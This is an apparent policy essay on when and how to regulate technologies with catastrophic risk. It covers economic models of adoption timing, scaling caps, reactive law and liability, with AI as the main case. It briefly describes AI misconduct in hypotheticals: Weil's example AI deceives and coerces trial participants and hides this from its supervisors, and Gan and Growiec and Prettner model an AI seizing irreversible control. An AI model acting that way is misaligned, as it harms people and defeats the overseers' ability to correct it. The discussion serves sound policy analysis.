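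To apply their formula to a single sector, suppose that the new technology produces 50 percent more than the old one today, and that after a disaster it would do damage worth twice its own output. The sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. People believe there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it has roughly a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year, and society discounts future gains and losses by 5 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, the sector should wait between five and six years before adopting it. If it improves by 4 percent, the wait should be between nine and ten years.

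Private firms in this model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. Where such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that prohibiting the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough, may help. This is a limited form of anticipatory law, since other sectors can still adopt the technology.

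The result depends heavily on the assumption that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume this mostly for simplicity, but add that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in full use. The model also assumes that a working government can still switch many sectors back after a disaster, so it applies less to extinction.

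### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that people discover harm only by using a technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls this "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without any use in the market.

A small example shows why this favours earlier adoption. A technology brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but if it is harmful it also does $4 billion of damage in each. If society had no way to learn whether the technology is harmful, it should adopt it only when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose the chance is 30 percent, and that full adoption in the first period will reveal whether the technology is harmful. Society loses $0.2 billion on average in the first period.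 If the technology proves harmful, society stops using it, but there is a 70 percent chance that it proves safe and brings another $1 billion in the second period. Over both periods, the trial is worth $0.5 billion on average, compared with zero for refusing the technology and never learning whether it is safe.

That example assumes that society can withdraw the technology. If it can't, the best initial level of adoption depends on how likely people think harm is. If they put the chance at 20 percent, they would adopt the technology fully if there were nothing to learn. When they expect to learn more, it is better to start with about two-thirds of full adoption, because they can't reverse it if the technology proves harmful. Somewhat more pessimistic people, who put the chance at 27 percent, would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn, but the chance to learn makes it worth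 adopting at a little under half of the full scale.

All of this assumes that society will survive the discovery. Suppose, in the reversible example, that society might discover a technology is harmful through a $1 trillion catastrophe. If a harmful technology has more than about a 1 in 600 chance of causing one, the expected loss exceeds the $0.5 billion the trial was worth. Gans notes that recent calls to restrict AI mostly concern job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which have precedents in earlier technologies. His argument for faster adoption is much stronger for these harms than for catastrophic risk.

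In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue against relying on trial and error for AI that could perform every economically valuable task better than people, because nobody could correct such a system if it took control while pursuing the wrong goals. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the system if the risk could not be reduced to zero. But if extra consumption is assumed to raise welfare without limit, the possible gains can outweigh the risk of extinction.

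Where they work, laboratory tests let regulators learn about a danger without exposing the public to it. Gans observes that they are common for medicines and building materials, because the results are a good guide to what happens in use. They are less reliable when harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and change behaviour only after millions of people have used it. He thinks better tests would be a fruitful aim for policy. He also favours funding several designs of AI, much as Collingridge recommended for technology in general, so that regulators have a safer one to turn to if the dominant design proves harmful.

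### Adaptive speed limits

In practice people learn about a danger both as time passes and as a technology spreads, and one can depend on the other. A side effect may appear only after a technology has been in use long enough and at a large enough scale. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm chooses how quickly to scale up a technology that it cannot later scale down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it wants to take more risk than society would like, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

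In one model, the regulator's best protection is to cap how far a firm may scale up in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. This gives society the highest guaranteed average payoff, whatever the firm privately knows and however keen on risk it is. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, given the evidence she has.

Suppose a regulator allows a company to operate at up to 100 sites this year, and the company stops at 60. The company may have private evidence of danger, or it may want to be able to halt next year if bad news arrives. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any scale it finds too risky should also be too risky for society, so the regulator has no reason to push it towards 100. If the company would prefer 300 sites, the cap limits it to 100 until more evidence is in.

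Among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. This matters for law because a company has little reason to believe a promise or threat that a future legislature would want to abandon.

The result supports capping the technology's scale but doesn't determine how strict the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous, which her experts disagree about. She also has to measure the technology's scale and impose penalties heavy enough that nobody exceeds the cap. The model contains only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival in another country keeps scaling up while the regulated firm waits.

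Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their reasoning to a 2023 open letter signed by prominent public figures. The signatories called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo remark that, with hindsight, this proposal "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

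They wrote this in June 2026, and it supports their point about learning by doing better than it supports any conclusion about catastrophic risk. If the hazard rate had been 2 percent a year, three years without a catastrophe would still have been about 94 percent likely, so a short quiet period does little to distinguish a risk of that size from no risk.

### Whether faster progress is safer

In the models of adoption and scaling above, society is safe from the technology as long as nobody uses it. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if the world already contains technologies that could end civilisation, every year it stays at its present level of technology carries some risk. Further progress may be the way to end that risk.

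The paper's argument depends on a distinction between state risk and transition risk, which Goff (2025) explains in a summary. A state risk recurs in each period that society spends at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once the technology is established.

Suppose civilisation will spend 100 years at its present level of technology, with an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at a more dangerous level, with a risk of 0.3 percent a year, after which the risk is negligible. The total risk is about 22 percent. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts half as long and the total falls to about 12 percent. With faster progress, people living 60 years from now would face a higher yearly risk because they would already be in the dangerous stage, but civilisation would be more likely to survive overall.

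Transition risk is different. If society carries out five experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 10 percent whether they take five years or fifty. Society can reduce it only by cancelling experiments or making them safer. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. In a passage quoted by the business commentary 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this trade-off can limit the safest rate of growth, but add that the rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

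Trammell and Aschenbrenner give another reason to expect progress to help. As people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise with technology for a while and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

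An objection that Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made to an early draft by Aschenbrenner also applies to the part about wealth. Shulman argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A model that treats humanity as a single decision-maker choosing how much to spend on safety leaves out this fear.

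Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result is about speeding up technology in general, including the technologies that protect people. It is a good reason for a legislature not to slow all research, which would delay vaccines along with dangerous pathogens. A law that restricts only the pathogen research lets vaccine work continue, so the result doesn't count against it unless the restricted research would have helped to reduce other risks.

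### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same distinction to AI over a period of months. Under some proposals for regulating AI companies, regulators would promise to keep the monthly hazard rate of a catastrophe below a ceiling and not to delay development so long that a rival could overtake. Gan asks whether regulators can guarantee both when nobody knows how much protection safety research provides.

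The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI models and doing safety research. Safety research lowers the hazard from every later AI model. The hazard comes partly from each month an AI model runs and partly from each advance to a stronger one.

In Gan's main scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so a regulator can stretch development to at most 30 months. The ceiling on the hazard rate is about 5 percent a month.

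Without any safety research, the danger from merely running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months if the company used all its computing power, and the whole task would take at least 17.2 months. If research were half as productive, the task would take more than 34 months, and no rule would let the regulator keep all her promises.

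Gan proposes that the company do the safety research first, putting all its computing power into it for a year and leaving its models as they are. The company then develops stronger models at the original pace, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, this work needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, and receive no services for the first two and a half years. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan would also leave a risk of about 8 percent, and customers would lose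 only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

A slowdown that produces no safety knowledge can make catastrophe more likely. Gan considers a rule that limits the share of computing power a company may use to build stronger models, so that development takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. In the main scenario, with research at its usual level, an extra month of delay helps most at the start and becomes harmful after about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the delay to make safer. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons lose their value, but in Gan's example it reduces the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

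The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgments, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers give much lower probabilities of catastrophe. The fall from 75 to 8 percent therefore depends on one group's beliefs, and a legislator who cites it should say so.

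The plan also works only if companies comply, outside assessors can measure a hazard that nobody has yet measured, and research on today's models protects people from much stronger ones. If half the knowledge from that research became useless as models improved, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Risk can also accumulate under a monthly ceiling. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is far lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

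### What would reverse the advice

In all these models, the right time to act depends on more than severity. They all imply that delay is more valuable when it produces knowledge, and that society should be most careful about steps it cannot take back. In most of the models that include an irreversible technology, proceeding at a limited pace is better than an immediate full rollout or a permanent ban. Growiec and Prettner's model is the exception, because it involves a system that humanity might get only one chance to build safely.

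The advice depends on how the danger can be discovered. If tests or the passage of time will reveal it, society can hold the technology back and still learn about it. If only use will reveal it, holding the technology back keeps people safe but also prevents them from learning about the danger, so a limited trial may be better as long as the first failure would be survivable. The advice also changes if people already face a serious risk that the technology would reduce, or if a rival will go ahead regardless, since one country's restraint then does less to keep the choice open.

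A regulator whose experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe can ask them how they would find out who is right. If they agree on a test, she has a reason to require it now and let the technology expand as the results come in. If they say that only wider use would settle the matter, and some of them think the first failure could kill millions, the case for learning by doing fails. She would then do better to hold the technology at its present scale and fund the development of a test, unless that scale is itself the main danger.

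## The case for slow, reactive law

Most economic models of when to legislate assume a lawmaker who wants what is best for society and can write the rule she has in mind. Critics of early law doubt both assumptions. Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest recent case for leaving new technology to the courts and existing law. He accepts some legal change but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

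### Print, magazines and elevators

Dickinson sees a pattern throughout history in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art" because it could spread approved doctrine. After Protestant reformers used it to spread their own, Church officials demanded to approve books before publication and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown had long punished people who wrote or printed seditious works, but by the time officials caught them, copies of a pamphlet might be all over the country. The Crown therefore began to license printers and had censors read books before they were published.

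The Crown made the same kind of argument that is now made for anticipatory law, that the harm spreads too fast for punishment to prevent it. The Crown was right about how pamphlets spread. But it was wrong to count criticism of the king as a harm, and the officials who made that judgment stood to lose power if they decided otherwise.

Popular magazines caused a milder alarm. In 1899 the Brooklyn Daily Eagle warned of a "brain-rot contagion" that would leave millions of Americans unable to concentrate. Dickinson treats this as a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for a burst of exaggerated public fear about a threat to society's values. Comic books suffered more from their own moral panic. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers who feared regulation adopted a code that restricted their content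 for decades.

Elevators are a better test because the danger was physical and real. Ropes on early hoists frayed and broke. Elisha Otis invented a brake that caught the platform if the rope failed, and in 1854 he demonstrated it in New York by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. The public took longer to convince, and one department store removed its passenger elevator because customers refused to ride in it. When accidents came to court, judges applied the ordinary law of negligence, which required owners to take reasonable care to make their elevators safe.

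Legislatures added detailed statutes on matters such as the strength of ropes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson suspects this rule did more to please the operators' union than to protect passengers.

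Some of these rules look silly now, but others required safety catches and automatic doors. Dickinson doesn't compare accident rates before and after legislatures imposed them. His history shows that lawmakers sometimes panic and sometimes write odd rules for real dangers, but it can't show how often they do either, because he chose the cases to illustrate the pattern.

### Why early statutes go wrong

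He then explains why we should expect the pattern to continue, starting with what legislators can know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that no central authority can collect it. Economists call this the knowledge problem. To write the best rules for self-driving cars, for example, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, which is difficult but possible. They would also need to know how people drive in each town and how much risk each person would accept for more convenience.

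People often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson says he had no idea how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. Collecting more data won't help if the information doesn't exist yet. Dickinson also says that researchers have studied moderate drinking for at least a century without settling whether it is good or bad for people, so he doubts that legislators can judge AI tools that are only a few years old.

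Even a well-informed legislature faces regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules or the officials meant to restrain it. A company with billions of dollars at stake will spend heavily to influence a bill, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow it. New technology makes capture easier because legislators have to ask the companies how their products work.

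Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill before voters could approve his. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the Act contained vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry. Large firms could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the Act gave users new rights and does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

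The officials who enforce a law have interests of their own. No agency can pursue every violation, and its choice of targets may reflect politics, a wish for publicity or an official's hope of a job in the industry. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for the harm they allow and seldom notices the benefits they prevent. Critics often make this complaint about drug regulators. Dickinson thinks supporters of new laws tend to compare an imperfect present with an ideal regulator who will never exist. The economist Harold Demsetz called this mistake the nirvana fallacy.

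Finally, laws are hard to change once made. In US administrative law, "ossification" means that the procedures for making and changing rules have become so burdensome that agencies avoid them. An agency has to analyse costs, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits, and the technology may have changed by the time it finishes. Statutes are also hard to repeal once companies have built their business around them. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that one large state's mistake can spread. A California rule on furniture flammability in effect became a national standard, and people only later understood how the flame retardants used to meet it harmed people's health.

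### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson's main case study, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, combines several of these problems. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to punish hackers, when few people used computers and many associated hacking with Soviet spies. It mainly protected government systems, making it a crime to enter one without authorisation or to obtain data by exceeding one's authorised access.

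In 1996 Congress extended the Act to any computer that affected interstate or foreign commerce, which came to include almost every machine connected to the internet. Amendments also let private parties sue. As computers spread through offices, most employers adopted policies on how staff could use them. An employee who broke such a policy by checking her personal email at work might be exceeding her authorised access, and so breaking a federal anti-hacking law. Companies used the Act in ordinary business and workplace disputes, and prosecutors could seek serious penalties for minor misconduct. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about how far the Act reached.

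The Supreme Court settled the main question in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police officer who was allowed to search a licence-plate database for work had searched it for private reasons. The Court held, six to three, that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to see the information whatever his purpose. The majority reasoned that if breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals.

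The case supports Dickinson's point that a mistake can last a long time, since 25 years passed between the 1996 amendment and the ruling. It is weaker evidence against acting early, because the original Act was fairly narrow and much of the trouble arose when Congress widened it ten years later without clarifying its vague central phrase. Dickinson relies on courts to adapt the law, but they took decades to agree on what that phrase meant.

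### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or jury to decide later whether someone met it. Dickinson takes the trade-off between them from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle the details beforehand, while standards are harder to apply because people have to predict what a court will decide.

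Dickinson prefers standards for fast-changing technology because a precise rule soon goes out of date. Dickinson and Frazier point to bills in California and New York that placed extra requirements on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The sponsors meant to cover only the very largest models, but many more will cross a fixed threshold as developers use more computing power.

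Defamation law shows how a general principle can adapt to new technology. A person who publishes a false and damaging statement is liable if she was at fault, even if nobody meant to write it. A Georgia court applied this principle to a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that the same principle can cover a chatbot that falsely tells users a mayor went to prison for bribery, so legislators don't need to pass a new statute.

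The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not fit this preference well. Its ban on exceeding authorised access worked more like a standard than a rule, and its vagueness gave prosecutors the discretion that Dickinson complains about. Some scholars had proposed a more precise reading, under which people would break the law only if they got round a technical barrier such as a password, so the office worker with her email would not have broken it.

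Another weakness of standards for catastrophic risk is that they get much of their content from court cases. Elevator owners learned what reasonable care meant partly from judgments about the many earlier accidents. A laboratory that works with a deadly virus can't learn this way if the first serious accident might kill millions. A legislature could still require it to take reasonable care, but someone would have to spell out in advance what that means.

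### Permissionless innovation

Dickinson concludes that innovation should proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. He takes this view from Thierer, who calls it permissionless innovation. Under it, people may develop and use new technology without asking for approval, and the law deals with injuries when they happen. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* summarises this approach to AI as the government enforcing existing laws and using soft law to help the industry regulate itself.

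In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that requiring developers to show that a technology is harmless before they release it would greatly limit innovation in AI and robotics, and would prevent the trial and error through which people discover better ways of doing things. Elevators fit his account, because broken ropes showed inventors what to fix, but the account assumes that people can recover from the errors.

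### Whether the argument survives severe risk

The harms in Dickinson's examples are all bounded. A falling elevator kills the people in it, and a libel ruins one person's reputation. Afterwards a court can hear the evidence, and the next builder or publisher can learn from the judgment. Severe risk does most damage to this part of his argument, since no court would survive human extinction, and the first lesson from a lesser catastrophe might cost 100 million lives. Reactive law remains reasonable here only if the smaller accidents that come first resemble the large one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. (Whether the fear of paying damages would make companies careful beforehand is a separate question.)

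Legislators don't become better informed when the stakes rise, and they know less about a catastrophe that has never happened than about elevator accidents. But they need to know less about what people want. Much of the knowledge problem comes from differences in people's preferences, such as how much insurance to buy, and almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a pandemic that began in a laboratory. Legislators still have to work out which rule would prevent the pandemic and what people would give up, and Dickinson's objection still applies to those questions. If they ban the wrong experiments, society loses the research and is no safer. The objection is much weaker against a reporting duty, which gives officials information that companies already have.

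The concern about regulatory capture also still applies, because a frightened legislature in a hurry may depend even more on the few companies that understand the technology. But companies can also use their influence to prevent a law. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Waiting may make capture worse. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that late regulation can leave a new group of billionaires ready to capture whatever rules come next.

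The interests of enforcers are harder to predict. Dickinson expects officials to be too cautious, because they fear blame for visible accidents. For a catastrophe without precedent, they may have the opposite incentive, because prevention brings little political reward, as Phillips-Robins described. Selective enforcement is a greater worry, because emergency powers over an important technology give officials more to abuse.

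Ossification is an argument against both early and late law. A mistaken emergency statute may last for decades and could keep a safer design off the market. But the procedures that make a bad rule hard to remove also delay a good one, which is a reason to begin earlier, or at least to draft the rule in advance.

### Thierer's exception for existential threats

Thierer (2020) accepts part of this criticism in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, and agrees that permissionless innovation is no longer the best default for some potential catastrophes, for which he writes that society needs "some prior restraints". His clearest examples are nuclear and chemical weapons. He suggests that the treaties on them could be models for limits on autonomous weapons and some uses of synthetic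 biology, though he leaves open how much of the limited spread of nuclear and chemical weapons is due to the treaties and how much to the cost of production.

He sees merit in Bostrom's suggestions to restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, raise the chance of catching people who would misuse them, and assess risks more carefully. But he thinks governments can't stop dangerous information from spreading, and that worldwide surveillance would create a different kind of disaster.

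Thierer's test for precaution can be read loosely or strictly, and the reading determines how much he concedes. He considers precaution most justifiable when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If meeting one of these criteria is enough, a threat of extinction qualifies even when it is uncertain and some years away. If a harm has to meet most of them, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in ten years may not qualify, since it is neither highly probable nor immediate. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* uses the stricter reading, describing his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. On that reading, legislators might start too late, because they can need to begin while a threat is still distant for their law to take effect in time.

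In 2023 he still allowed precautionary rules for particular uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. But he called a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, and he thought pauses in development would be futile because many countries would refuse to stop while their adversaries continued. Dickinson and Frazier also allow an exception: they would accept targeted, temporary statutes to fill specific gaps in the common law where truly novel, systemic risks emerge.

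### False alarms and dangerous remedies

Defenders of reactive law also question warnings of catastrophe. Anyone can claim that a technology threatens humanity, and Thierer thinks that many people do so carelessly, which he calls threat inflation. His example is a 2016 speech on weapons of mass destruction in which Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, also warned about artificial intelligence, 3D printing and synthetic biology as if the dangers were roughly equal. Legislators who treat every such warning as an emergency may neglect the few that deserve an urgent response. The mistaken alarms in Dickinson's history are a further reason to doubt such warnings.

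A poor record of past warnings should lower a legislator's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but how much it should change her vote depends on what the law costs and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose 99 warnings in 100 are false, nobody can tell which one is true, and responding to each costs $1 billion. Legislators would spend $100 billion to address one real danger. They would waste most of that money if their response prevented $10 billion of harm, but they would spend it well if it prevented $1 trillion. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against expensive restrictions based on thin evidence, but a weaker one against cheap precautions. For extinction, the historical record can contain only false warnings, because nobody would be left to record a true one.

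A more troubling reply is that early law could itself lead to catastrophe. Thierer argues that some proposals for AI would replace a hypothetical existential risk from extremely capable AI with a very real one from authoritarian control over computing and science. If anyone could build a dangerous technology at home, a government might have to watch everyone to enforce a ban, and it could misuse that power long after the original danger had passed. This is a serious objection to severe controls, but not to a reporting duty for a few large laboratories. Thierer also contrasts the two risks too sharply, since authoritarian control over computing is a forecast too, and he has to show how likely it is.

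Early law can also block technology that would protect people. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer says that precaution has essentially regulated nuclear power out of existence. He exaggerates, since many countries still run reactors, but his example has some merit because the alternative was often coal. A regulator can answer this objection by counting the net change in risk, as in the cost-of-delay formula.

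### Early law and badly designed law

Several of these objections have little to do with timing. Capture, selective enforcement and ossification can spoil any statute about a particular technology, even one passed after a disaster. A legislature acting a week after ten thousand deaths may well be more panicked and hurried than one acting before anyone has died. These problems support Dickinson's preference for general law over special statutes, but they do not show that a late statute will be better than an early one.

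Two objections apply to all early law. Legislators know less before a harm than after it, and some of the dangers they act on will turn out not to exist. Careful drafting can't remove either problem, although mistakes do less harm when the law imposes only a light duty.

The other objections apply to particular designs for early laws. A legislature can act early without fixing a permanent computing threshold, creating a vague crime, setting up mass surveillance or banning a whole field of research. It can also exempt small firms from costs that only large ones can bear. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will take this care, because elections reward visible action more than patient revision. If they are right, the same pressure will affect the laws politicians write after a disaster.

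Peter Salib, who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, wrote in Lawfare in 2025 about a puzzling pattern among writers he admires, most recently Frazier. They say that AI could soon cause disasters that kill thousands or even millions of people, and agree that targeted laws against such disasters are needed, but they oppose those laws when legislators propose them. The critics may be right about the flaws in each bill, but their agreement that laws are needed has no practical effect if no bill ever satisfies them. A legislator can reasonably ask them to draft one they would support.

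## Whether liability after the harm can deter a catastrophe

Unless a court issues an injunction to stop a dangerous activity, reactive law can prevent a catastrophe only if the prospect of paying for the damage makes people careful beforehand. This often works for ordinary accidents. Suppose a factory has a 1 percent chance each year of an explosion that would do $100 million of damage to its neighbours, and a new valve would halve that chance. If the owner has to pay for the damage, the valve saves her $500,000 a year on average, so she will buy it if it costs $300,000 a year, even if no official knows that such valves exist.

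Under strict liability, someone who causes harm must pay for it however careful she was. Under the more common negligence rule, she pays only if she took less care than a court thinks reasonable. In *Liability for accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, shows that either rule can lead people to take the right precautions, but that the negligence rule gives them no reason to limit how often they run the risk. A laboratory that takes reasonable care owes nothing for any harm it still causes, so it may carry out too many dangerous experiments.

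### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and direct safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know their own technology better than officials do. A regulator who misjudges what a precaution costs or achieves will sometimes demand the wrong one. By contrast, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm that occurred.

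The threat of damages deters less if the injurer can't pay them or if no victim sues. For example, people exposed to an invisible, odourless carcinogen may never learn what made them ill. Courts can partly correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If victims identify only one polluter in four, a court can charge that polluter four times the harm, but the polluter must then be able to pay that much.

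Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But society bears these costs only after an accident, whereas it pays safety inspectors every year.

Shavell concludes that the law broadly follows these factors. Liability deals with the typical accident, while regulators directly control many serious hazards to health and the environment.

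The factors conflict when the harm would be catastrophic. The company still knows the technology best, and courts cost little if disasters are rare, which both favour liability. But the company is less likely to be able to pay, and there may be nobody left to sue. These problems get worse as the harm grows, and the company's better knowledge does little to prevent the harm if the company has no reason to act on it.

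### A harm larger than the company

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they could not pay the full damages a court might award. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies this to an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it might build the plant anyway and spend too little on safety.

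The same is true of much larger companies. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.2 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. It could pay at most 1 percent of the loss. A $5 billion precaution that halved the risk would save society $100 billion on average but reduce the company's expected payment by only $1 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

The company would lose its $1 trillion whether the harm came to $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion. Once the harm exceeds what the company can lose, greater severity gives it no further financial reason to prevent the harm, even though society has more reason to do so.

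The company has even less reason to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. A containment system that reduced a $100 trillion disaster to a $50 trillion one would save it nothing, since the company would be bankrupt either way. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that people who can't pay for the harm may be too careful when precautions make an accident less likely, but never when precautions only make it smaller. They may be too careful because they would lose the money in an accident anyway, which makes spending it on safety cheaper for them. This hardly matters for rare catastrophes, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident makes a dollar of safety spending only about a tenth of a cent cheaper.

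Negligence law works somewhat better than strict liability here. Suppose the precaution that halves the risk costs only $1.5 billion. Under strict liability, the company still refuses it, because it lowers the company's expected payment only from $2 billion to $1 billion. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the company buys it, because a careful company owes no damages and its expected payment falls to nothing. But a court has to be able to say what reasonable care would have been, which is hard for a danger without precedent.

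Human extinction would leave no court to award damages and no one to claim them. The people who run a dangerous company would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts this in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), but says they would not feel the loss of eight billion other people and all future civilisation as strongly as their own deaths. He groups extinction with any disaster that would stop the legal system from working or produce damages too large to collect. He thinks the law has to make companies pay for such risks in some other way.

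### Weil's punitive damages

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore wants courts to make defendants pay for the risk of those scenarios in smaller cases where it appears the harm could easily have been much worse. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss.

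Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average losses of $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

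Weil combines this with strict liability because he considers developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, abnormally dangerous. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the law makes people pay for injuries even if they were careful. He argues that negligence law would only push developers to adopt established safety practices. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, he wants developers to have a financial reason to look for new methods, or to wait until someone finds one.

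Weil also wants legislators to require liability insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to release its system unless it could find an affordable policy or raise enough money to cover the risk itself. Insurance would also help with developers who underestimate the danger, because they would have to convince a more cautious insurer. According to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), he was still proposing this combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in February 2026.

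### Warning cases, courts and time

Punitive damages can deter a catastrophe only if smaller accidents are likely to come first. Suppose again that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.2 percent risk of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss to society is $200 billion. If a smaller accident has a 10 percent chance of reaching court first, the court would have to award $2 trillion to make the company face the full expected loss. The company can pay only $1 trillion, so its expected payment would be $100 billion. That is half the expected loss, but 50 times the $2 billion it would face for the catastrophe under ordinary strict liability. If that chance is only 1 percent, the expected payment falls to $10 billion.

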